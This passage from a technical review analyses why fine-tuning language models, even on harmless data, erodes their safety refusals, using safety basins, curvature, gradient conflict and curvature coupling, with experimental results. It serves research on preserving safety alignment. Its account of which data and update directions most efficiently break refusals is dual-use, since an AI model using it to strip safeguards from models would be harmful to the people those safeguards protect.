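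Peng and colleagues identified refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is fast but unreliable. In one of their tests, a pretrained model repeated its instructions, and the search counted this as a refusal. The search could also count nonsense from a model damaged by noise as compliance if it contained no refusal phrases. However, they found fluent answers at high compliance rates, so the loss of refusals was not simply a general breakdown.

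Chen and colleagues found basins for other abilities as well. They attribute the gradual decline in the earlier study to its measuring ability by the probability of the correct text. The landscape of Qwen2.5-7B was smooth when they scored the model by probability, but had a flat floor and steep sides when they scored its answers as right or wrong.

The basin's shape therefore comes partly from the scoring, since a refusal can become less probable and still be the model's most likely answer. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the shape, because answers inside the basin often changed in wording but stayed correct. A wide basin shows that a behaviour survives noise, but the loss inside it may not be flat.

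#### The width of the basins

In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge and wider than the one for coding, so refusal was less sensitive to parameter changes than coding was. In the Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the one for general knowledge. Peng and colleagues also ranked an earlier Mistral model below two Llama models on the average depth of the safety basin.

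Qwen's raw scores show that the match is approximate. Its safety score stayed at 100% up to a noise scale of 0.001, while its scores for general knowledge and mathematics did not change until the noise scale exceeded 0.0015. The coding score fell from 88% without noise to 80% at a scale of 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006.

The absolute width of the safety basin is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give inconsistent figures for it. They use a noise level of 0.003 in their main example, but elsewhere they report basins at 0.01 and say they chose 0.03 for the same analysis. Comparisons between abilities in one model are more trustworthy because the same noise affected them all.

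Larger models also had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear basin, while the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7B model. Random changes may therefore damage large models less easily than results from small models suggest.

#### The worst direction

Chen and colleagues also used gradients to search for the direction that raises the loss most, with the same total change to the weights as in the noise test. Every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they tested along this direction.

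This shows that a basin can be wide in almost every direction and still have a cliff on one side. It does not show whether refusal has the steepest cliff. All the curves reached complete failure at the first point and overlapped, which could hide even a large difference in sensitivity between refusal and mathematics. Smaller steps might separate the curves.

#### Directions that fine-tuning takes

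Fine-tuning moves a model in a direction somewhere between a random one and the worst one. To see where, Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along the weight changes from three kinds of training. The basin was about as wide as in random directions along the path to Qwen's official long-context version, and narrower along the path from fine-tuning on Alpaca. Along the path from harmful fine-tuning, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived.

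They found a similar contrast with two sets of programming examples, one of deliberately insecure code and one of secure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the gradient from the insecure code than along the gradient from the secure code, but the basin for general knowledge was about equally wide along both. A direction can therefore be steep for refusal even when it is flat for general ability.

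Studies of other models also indicate that random directions make a model look more robust than it is. *LoX* (2025) plotted the harmful-compliance rate of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B along real directions from fine-tuning on Alpaca and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The model lay in a narrow valley, close to the edge of the safe region. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) used gradient-based directions and found sudden rises in loss at similar positions in the two Llama-3 8B models it compared.

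*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plots the safety of Llama-2-7B as its weights move along two directions. The "alignment direction" is the difference between the model's weights with and without safety training, and the harmful direction comes from fine-tuning on harmful data. The model stayed safe under large moves along the alignment direction, but only under small ones along the harmful direction. The paper attributes the danger to directions at right angles to the alignment direction. The right angle cannot fully explain the danger, because random directions are also almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and Peng and colleagues found that the same model tolerates fairly large random moves.

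The distances reported by Chen and colleagues show how much direction matters. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves Qwen2.5-7B a distance of about 251. The pretrained and chat versions are only 26 apart, so all the training that turned one into the other, including any training to refuse, moved the model about a tenth as far as the noise does. Fine-tuning on Alpaca moved the chat model just 3.14 at the higher of two learning rates.

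Chen and colleagues propose that harmless fine-tuning should preserve abilities as long as it stays inside the basin, and that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage. Guo and colleagues' results contradict this for refusal. After they fine-tuned the same Qwen chat model on 100 Alpaca examples, it complied with 63.6% of harmful requests. If they used Adam, their settings limited the change in each weight to roughly 0.00125, less than half the standard deviation of the noise. The model would then have lost most of its refusals well within the distance it could tolerate in a random direction.

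### Why refusal can be sharp, flat and concentrated

None of the three comparisons establishes that the loss is steeper on refusal data than on normal data. Guo and colleagues compare how concentrated the curvature is, Chen and colleagues find basins of similar width in two of three models, and the plot in *Attack via Overfitting* may not compare the two datasets. The terms "sharp", "flat" and "concentrated" do not contradict each other, because they describe different properties of a loss landscape.

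Suppose a model has a billion weights, and all the curvature of its refusal loss lies in one direction. Refusals fail when the loss rises by 0.7. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) gives a formula for the longest step $\delta$ that is safe in every direction:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - L(\theta))}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the current refusal loss and $\tau$ is the loss at which refusals fail. For a typical random direction, the average curvature (the trace divided by the number of weights) can replace the top eigenvalue. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* uses the same average to calculate the expected damage from a random update.

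Now suppose that safety training lowers the curvature in the steep direction from 100 to 1, a hundredfold fall like the one that Guo and colleagues measured:

| | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature in the steep direction | 100 | 1 |
| Share of curvature in that direction | 100% | 100% |
| Longest safe step in that direction | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Longest safe step in a random direction | about 3,700 | about 37,000 |

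After safety training, the model is flatter than before, but its curvature is just as concentrated. The loss stays low over long distances in random directions but rises sharply after a short step in one direction. Although curvature falls a hundredfold, the longest safe step becomes only ten times as long, because the damage grows with the square of the distance.

Whether this model keeps refusing depends on the direction of the update. An update of length 3 would break its refusals if about 16% of its squared length lay in the steep direction. For a random update, the expected share in that direction is one billionth. A low top eigenvalue or a wide basin is therefore not enough to show that refusals will survive fine-tuning.

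The same landscape can also be flat near the current weights and sharp farther away, because the curvature on memorized refusals rises as the weights move. When the one-weight model refuses with probability 0.99, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.7 after a move of 11.9, but it actually rises that much after a move of 4.6. Guo and colleagues measured curvature at the model's current weights, where such a landscape is flat. A loss plot like the one in *Attack via Overfitting* can extend to the steep part, and a benchmark score may not change until the weights reach it.

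## Why training on unrelated data disturbs refusal

A random change to the weights would almost never disturb refusal, however sharp the minimum is, because almost none of the change would lie in the few directions where the loss rises steeply. Sharpness can explain why refusals are easy to damage, but not why training on harmless data moves the weights in a damaging direction.

### How little a random update would do

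*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* calculates the average damage from a random update. Suppose a model with $n$ weights moves a distance $h$ along a random direction $u$ of length 1. The squares of the $n$ entries of $u$ add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$, and the products of different entries average zero. The average rise in refusal loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rise}] \approx \frac{h^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[u^\top F u] = \frac{h^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F)$$

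where $F$ is the Fisher matrix on refusal data, which the paper uses in place of the Hessian.

In a model with a billion weights and one steep direction with a curvature of 100, a step of length 0.1 along that direction would raise the refusal loss by 0.5. A random step of the same length would raise it by $5\times10^{-10}$ on average. Even if the curvature were a thousand times as high, the random step would do no noticeable harm, so the real updates that disturb refusal must lean towards the steep directions.

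An update can be nearly perpendicular to the steep direction and still break refusal. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen chat model on Alpaca, its weights moved a distance of 3.14. If the curvature in the steep direction is 100, a move of that length raises the refusal loss by 0.7 when only 0.14% of its squared length lies in that direction. The cosine between the update and the steep direction is then about 0.04. This is close to a right angle, but a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, more than a thousand times smaller.

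Researchers have proposed three explanations for why training on unrelated data disturbs refusal. Training on helpful answers may make the model less likely to refuse in general. Some harmless training examples may resemble harmful ones. Or training may start at right angles to the directions in which small changes affect refusal most, then curve towards them.

### A direction shared by all refusals

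If a model refuses everything, every helpful answer in the training data pushes against refusal. To see how this affects harmful prompts, let $m(x)$ be the margin on a prompt $x$, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model refuses. One step of gradient descent on a helpful answer to a harmless prompt $x$ changes the margin on a harmful prompt $x'$ by about

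$$\Delta m(x') \approx -\eta\, s(x)\;\nabla m(x)\cdot\nabla m(x')$$

The change is large if the model tends to refuse the harmless prompt and the two margins depend on the weights in similar ways. In the fragile two-weight model from earlier, the harmless refusal probability is 0.91 and the inner product is 1. A step with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the margin on harmful prompts by 0.46. In the sturdy model, which refuses harmless prompts with probability 0.01, the same step lowers that margin by 0.005.

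*Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a more general version of this formula to explain over-refusal. The researchers trained three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The gradients for these prompts and for harmful ones stayed similar throughout training. Over-refusal fell when the researchers first trained the models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently.

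The inner product is the same whichever prompt comes first, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for the influence of one training step. So if training a model to refuse harmful prompts makes it more likely to refuse harmless ones, training it to comply with those harmless prompts can make it more likely to comply with the harmful ones.

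This account fits the overfitted models in *Attack via Overfitting*, which refuse almost everything, but it fits ordinary chat models less well. Ordinary chat models already answer harmless prompts, so $s(x)$ is close to zero and the push should be weak. Yet in experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning an ordinary Llama chat model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised its harmful-compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%.

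A broader version of the account could cover these models. The answers in a fine-tuning dataset may differ from a chat model's usual answers in style, and refusal may depend on the same weights as that style. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide some evidence for this. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly and compared examples with large gradients, examples with middling gradients and a random selection. The table gives the harmful-compliance rates:

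| Model | Before fine-tuning | Large gradients | Random selection | Middling gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with large gradients were typically short-answer tasks, which the chat models would have answered at greater length. Training on them also left the models' predictions closer to those of the pretrained models than training on examples with moderate gradients did. One would expect this if learning to give short answers partly undid the training that turned the pretrained models into chat models.

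Large gradients also move the weights further, which could explain some of the difference. But Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of the gradients was not enough to prevent the damage, so distance is probably not the whole reason. Their direct evidence about direction is weak. In the last layer, large gradients matched the direction between the chat and pretrained models only slightly better than medium-sized ones, with a similarity of 0.119 against 0.104 in one Qwen matrix and 0.104 against 0.102 in Llama's feed-forward block. They found no difference in the middle layers.

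### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

The gradient-conflict account attributes the damage to particular examples. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) defines a conflict as a negative inner product between the gradient on the new task, $g_{\text{new}}$, and the gradient on refusal data, $g_{\text{ref}}$. A small step that lowers the new loss then raises the refusal loss. The paper's remedy subtracts the conflicting part of the new gradient:

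$$g'_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}$$

A harmless example can conflict with refusal if its gradient is similar to that of a harmful example. In the one-margin model, the gradients for complying with a harmful prompt and for refusing it point in exactly opposite directions, because training on compliance lowers the margin and training on refusal raises it. A harmless example whose gradient is similar to the compliance gradient therefore also lowers the margin.

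In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that gradients on safety data occupy few directions, that gradients on useful tasks spread over many more, and that the two are often negatively correlated. When they removed the part of the task gradient that conflicted with the safety gradient, the models kept nearly all their safety and still learned the new task. This is good evidence that the conflicting part causes much of the loss of safety. It doesn't show whether the conflict comes from a few unusual examples or from a small gradient component that most examples share.

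#### Fine-tuning on low-conflict examples

The low-conflict runs by Guo and colleagues, used earlier to compare two safety-trained Llama models, also test whether low-conflict examples are safe. The table adds the original chat model. It gives the harmful-compliance rates after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, either chosen at random or ranked lowest for conflict by one of two published methods:

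| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, method of He and colleagues | Low conflict, method of Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Low-conflict examples usually did less damage, but the rate was above 52% in every case. In one case, it was seven points higher than with random examples. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how badly refusal fails but that refusal can fail without it.

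Conflict may have a larger effect at the other extreme. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had identified as high in conflict. The model's average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.11 to 3.70, but only to 1.76 after training on 100 random examples. With LoRA, the difference disappeared (1.18 and 1.31).

The low-conflict test does not rule out conflict as the main cause. The ranking is relative, so the examples ranked lowest for conflict can still conflict with refusal if all of Alpaca does to some degree. The ranking also describes gradients before fine-tuning, and these may have come to conflict with refusal as the weights changed over the roughly 25 steps of each run.

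#### Whether refusal has directions of its own

Removing a conflict without harming the new task is possible only if refusal and useful abilities depend on different directions in weight space. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). They identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights, then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers.

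The updates from both kinds of fine-tuning overlapped with these directions to a similar degree. However, when the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along them, it had more effect than a random part of the same size, both in improving mathematics and in increasing harmfulness. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the same directions from the resulting update, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell.

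These results suggest why updates tend to lie along directions that matter for refusal. A gradient is built from the sensitivities of the model's outputs to its weights, so it tends to have larger components along directions in which the outputs change easily. If refusal depends on the same directions, almost any effective training will disturb it to some extent, even if the training data doesn't specifically conflict with refusal.

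Other findings suggest the opposite. Zhang and colleagues preserved safety without losing task performance, and *LSSF* describes a safety subspace that is separate from general abilities and stays stable during fine-tuning. The findings may differ because Ponkshe and colleagues derived the subspace from changes in the weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues used gradients. Safety training can move the weights far in a direction where the refusal loss is not steep.

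### Curvature that bends the path

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that fine-tuning can damage refusal even if its first step avoids every sensitive direction. The gradient of the new task changes as the weights move, which can turn later updates towards the sensitive directions.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, and let $H_{\text{new}}$ be the Hessian of that loss. The sensitive subspace contains the $d$ leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$ on refusal data, and $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in this subspace. The paper's Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

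1. The curvature of the refusal loss is concentrated in the sensitive subspace. Each of the $d$ leading eigenvalues is at least $\lambda$, and all the others add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. The first update almost avoids the subspace: $\|Pg\| \le \varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the new task turns the path into the subspace: $\|F^{1/2}P\,H_{\text{new}}\,g\| \ge \gamma$. The factor $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to steeper directions.

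The analysis replaces separate training steps with a continuous path along which the weights always move against the gradient. Training time $t$ then corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For short times, the path is

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H_{\text{new}}\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term is the initial direction, which has almost no component in the sensitive subspace. The second term describes the bend. The $O(t^3)$ term is an error that grows no faster than the cube of the time.

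The paper's first theorem gives the cost of entering the subspace. For a small total change $\Delta$ in the weights, the refusal loss rises by at least

$$\tfrac12\,\|F^{1/2}P\Delta\|^2 - O(\|\Delta\|^3)$$

The second theorem gives the speed of entry. Let $D(t)$ be the distance that the path has moved into the subspace by time $t$, weighted by $F^{1/2}$ as in the third condition. Then

$$D(t) \ge \tfrac12\gamma t^2 - O(t^3) - \varepsilon t$$

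The paper combines the two theorems by substituting the distance from the second into the first theorem's expression for damage. If the error terms are negligible, the distance is at least $\gamma t^2/2$. Half the square of that is $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. The paper states the result as proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but $\lambda$ drops out of its proof because $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.

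#### An example of a bending path

Suppose a model has two weights, a refusal loss of $50w_1^2$, and a new task with the loss $w_1w_2-w_2$. Starting from $w_1=w_2=0$, training on the new task at first changes only $w_2$, which doesn't affect the refusal loss. But as $w_2$ grows, the new loss develops a slope along $w_1$, so training starts to change $w_1$ too, and the refusal loss rises steeply.

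| Training time | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Refusal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.100 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | −0.020 | 0.201 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | −0.081 | 0.411 | 0.33 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the refusal loss by about 16. If there were no bend, but the new task's gradient had a constant component of 0.1 along $w_1$, the refusal loss would be 0.005, 0.02 and 0.08 at the same three times. Even a small constant component along $w_1$ therefore raises the refusal loss more than the bend does at first, though the bend raises it more later.

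#### Gaps in the theory

The proof shows that the path bends into the sensitive subspace, but not that the damage always grows as the fourth power of time. Its error term can be proportional to $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for short times (a hundred times as large at $t=0.01$).

The gap matters when the floor of the refusal valley is curved. If the refusal loss in the example is instead $50(w_1+w_2^2/2)^2$, the curvature at the start is the same and all three conditions still hold, but the path almost follows the valley floor, so the refusal loss at time 0.4 is 0.0005 instead of 0.33. An appendix extends the theory to sensitive subspaces that rotate during training, if the coupling outweighs the rotation, but that proof has the same error term.

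The theory also assumes that the starting model is optimal on the refusal data, meaning its probabilities exactly match the reference distribution of answers. The refusal gradient is then zero, and the rise in loss equals the average KL divergence from the starting model. Another appendix assumes only that the loss rises by at least $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ minus a cubic error.

The assumption of exact optimality is a poor fit for a model that has memorized refusals. If the data contain one fixed refusal for each prompt, an optimal model gives that refusal a probability of 1. The Fisher matrix is then zero, so the model has no sensitive directions. The assumption better suits a model that has learned a range of possible refusals.

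Real optimizers also differ from the continuous path. Suppose the steep direction is $(2,-1)$ and the gradient is $(1,2)$, at right angles to it. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so its first step changes both weights by the same amount. A tenth of that step's squared length lies in the steep direction. Adam can therefore move the weights along the steep direction for refusal immediately, even if the path doesn't bend.

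#### What the experiments tested

The paper's eigenvalue measurements, described earlier, support the first of the three conditions. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 1.24 for Qwen and 1.11 for Llama. Afterwards, they were:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
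|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 high-conflict Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

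For each fine-tuned model, they used compressed versions of the weight changes to calculate an overlap score, $\Delta^\top F\Delta$, which is twice the second-order estimate of the damage. With full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the more damaging datasets from the others, but it did not identify the high-conflict Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA changes the model's leading directions, so a Fisher matrix computed before fine-tuning becomes less relevant.

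The overlap score measures only where an update ended, so a high score could result from a shared direction, a conflict or a bend. The experiments did not measure $\gamma$ or test whether damage grows as the fourth power of time, so they do not support curvature coupling over the other accounts.

They consider the necessary curvature calculation too computationally demanding at present, but a rough estimate of $\gamma$ may be feasible. Computing the vector $H_{\text{new}}\,g$ takes one Hessian-vector product, and the vector's length after multiplication by $F^{1/2}$ depends only on its inner products with the gradients that make up $F$. For 100 refusals, there are about 100 of these gradients.

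### How the accounts could be told apart

The accounts make different predictions about which data do damage, how quickly the damage grows and what would prevent it:

| Account | Damaging data | Early growth of damage from a refusal minimum | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | Most helpful answers, while the model still refuses harmless prompts | Square of training time | Teaching the model to answer harmless prompts beforehand |
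| Gradient conflict | Examples that conflict with refusal from the start | Square of training time | Leaving out those examples or removing the conflict |
| Curvature coupling | Data that bend the path, even without an initial conflict | Fourth power of training time | Correcting the path throughout training |

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal more with some datasets than with others. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* trained seven chat models with LoRA on five harmless datasets, using 1,600 examples and three random seeds for each combination. Alpaca raised the harmful-compliance rate by at least 10 points in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed the rate by only a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised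 it by 23 to 35 points.

These results count against the simplest shared-direction account, because chat models already answer all these kinds of prompts. They fit the broader version if instruction data change the style of answers in a way that mathematics data usually do not. They also fit gradient conflict if most instruction examples conflict slightly with refusal, which would explain why even the lowest-conflict Alpaca examples did so much damage in Guo and colleagues' test.

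The timing of the damage does not directly support the fourth-power law. In the runs that weakened refusal, the harmful-compliance rate typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 of 200 steps. If the rise had followed a fourth power throughout, those 25 steps would have produced about 0.02% of it. This does not refute the law, which covers only early training and describes loss rather than compliance. But any fourth-power growth probably ended within those 25 steps.

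*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* predicts that a defence that removes the part of each update lying in the initial sensitive subspace will fail unless it tracks how the subspace changes. Its example is the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). If the subspace stays fixed, however, removing that part of every update prevents the weights from moving along the subspace at all. In the example with the refusal loss $50w_1^2$, the model would never leave $w_1=0$. The prediction therefore depends on the subspace rotating, and the stability that *LSSF* reports is evidence against much rotation.

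A more direct test would record the refusal loss and the update's component in the sensitive subspace after each of the first few steps. If that component is present from the first step, a shared direction, a conflict or the optimizer's rescaling could explain it. If it starts near zero and grows with the square of training time, the training path is bending into the subspace. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent would isolate Adam's effect.

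## Experiments that change sharpness and then measure forgetting

The second premise of the sharp-valley explanation is that a small weight change does more damage in a sharp minimum than in a flat one. Researchers have tested this by making language models sharper or flatter and then changing their weights. The models had learned from billions or trillions of tokens of varied text and had not overfitted to a narrow dataset, so the experiments show how sharpness affects forgetting, but not whether overfitting causes sharpness. They also measure the loss of general ability, not of refusals.

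The earlier evidence was a correlation. In *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, then trained separate copies on two less similar datasets. The MMLU score fell from 40.5% to 33.5% after training on one and to 23.3% after training on the other. The researchers' own three measures of sharpness rose in the same order, though by 8% at most. The comparison covers only three models, and the researchers measured sharpness after the forgetting, so the increase in sharpness could have been a result of the forgetting.

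Li and colleagues also tried SAM during the second round of fine-tuning. The average score on general benchmarks was 51.9 before that round, 45.2 after ordinary training and 52.2 after SAM training. However, they gave the SAM run one pass over the data and the ordinary run two, to equalize compute. SAM also changed the fine-tuning rather than the sharpness of the starting point, so this result is only weak evidence about the second premise.

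### Longer pretraining

Springer and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, at whichever learning rate worked best on the new task. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints always performed better. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse than the one with 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint had dropped to about the level of one with 1.5 trillion tokens.

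This overtraining effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the effect might still appear with longer pretraining.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each in a separate run whose learning rate fell to zero. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to predictions on pretraining text in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

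The pattern was less regular with the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. For four of the six fine-tuning datasets, predictions on pretraining text eventually got worse with longer pretraining. A model pretrained for longer may learn the new task best at a lower learning rate, which partly offsets its greater sensitivity. Overtraining appears when the best learning rate falls too slowly to compensate for the increase in sensitivity.

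#### Why learning more can increase sensitivity

Springer and colleagues also derived the effect in a simple network that multiplies its input by two matrices of size $d\times d$. During pretraining, this network learns one pattern after another, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ then disturbs every weight. Learning one more pattern, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the average loss under noise by at least

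$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Representing the new pattern removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but the network needs larger weights to do so, and these amplify the noise, adding $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss.

When $d=100$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the value of $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss under noise by 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 0.2 raises the loss under noise by 0.06, even though it lowers the loss without noise by 0.04. Longer pretraining therefore improves the network's loss without noise while worsening its loss under noise. The sensitivity in this example comes from learning real patterns, without any overfitting.

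#### A gentler change of data

The damage from overtraining also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from general text to a narrow dataset. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares this with gradually changing from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, and with mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the new data throughout. Both alternatives reduced the damage while maintaining strong performance on the new task. Forgetting therefore depends on more than sharpness before fine-tuning, because different training from the same weights can preserve more of the old ability. This agrees with the second-order estimate, which depends on both the update and the curvature.

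### Learning-rate decay and the edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers whose top Hessian eigenvalue settled at about $2/\eta$, called the edge of stability, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Training tends to make the loss sharper until the eigenvalue reaches this level. Beyond it, the steps overshoot along the direction of highest curvature and can move the weights into a flatter region.

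The learning rate limits how sharp a model can become. The maximum sharpness is 2,000 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this improves the model's predictions, but it also allows the model to become sharper.

The exact ceiling on sharpness applies to plain gradient descent on a whole dataset, but language models train on small batches with optimizers such as Adam. Rofin and colleagues acknowledged that nobody has proved language models follow the same pattern, and they tested whether the models' sharpness at least rises when the learning rate falls.

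Sharpness was estimated with a noise-based KL measure on pretraining checkpoints from five language models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3, are especially informative because their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness on pretraining text stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

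Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining for the same number of steps. With a high fine-tuning learning rate, later checkpoints forgot more. In SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. The amount by which fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations stayed constant up to that point and then jumped too.

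The timing makes a link between learning-rate decay, sharpness and forgetting plausible, but the researchers say they cannot technically claim causation. Lowering the learning rate also improves the model, which could itself change how the model responds to fine-tuning. In their short continuation of SmolLM3's pretraining, described earlier, sharpness did not rise as expected. A sharper model may also learn more of the new task in the same number of steps, so part of the extra forgetting could come from that extra learning.

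Experiments on a small linear model with 100 features allowed more control, because fine-tuning could start from points of different sharpness at the same learning rate. The more time the model spent in sharp regions, the more it forgot of the features the new task did not need. This supports a causal effect of sharpness on forgetting, though in a model much simpler than a language model.

#### Decay or the number of tokens

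Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, and not the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining. But the final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues trained small models whose learning rates all ended at zero, and those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

The two findings are compatible if sharpness takes time to rise. With the same batch size and peak learning rate, a run on 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps below any given learning rate as a run on 4 billion. The longer run would then have more time to become sharp, even though both end at the same learning rate.

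A more direct test is to pre-train without the decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained this way perform better after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues cite it as evidence that decay takes models into sharper regions.

### How SAM finds flatter minima

Ordinary training computes the gradient at the current weights. SAM first moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill and computes the gradient there:

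$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

SAM undoes the uphill move $\epsilon$ and applies the update to the original weights $\theta$. For small $\rho$, the loss at the uphill point is about $L(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$, so SAM favours places where both the loss and its slope are low. In a narrow valley, the slope is steep even close to the bottom. Each step requires two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

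The earlier model with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, whose minima are sharper the more unequal its two weights are, shows how this changes the outcome. The quantity $w_1^2-w_2^2$ measures the imbalance, which is 3.64 at the point (2, 0.6). From there, one step changes the imbalance as follows:

| Method | Learning rate | Reduction in imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0016% |
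| SAM with $\rho=0.05$ | 0.01 | 0.033% |
| Ordinary gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.16% |

At the same learning rate, SAM reduces the imbalance about 20 times as much as ordinary training. Raising the learning rate tenfold also increases the reduction, which grows with the square of the step size. Each step reduces the imbalance only slightly, but in real training each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they keep moving and the small reductions accumulate.

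### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues changed sharpness through SAM and the learning rate in models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters. They compared the results with AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks the weights. They pretrained the models on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates. This gave each pretrained model a curve showing the least forgetting at each level of performance on the new task. Comparing these curves avoids crediting a model with resistance to forgetting when it has only learned less of the new task.

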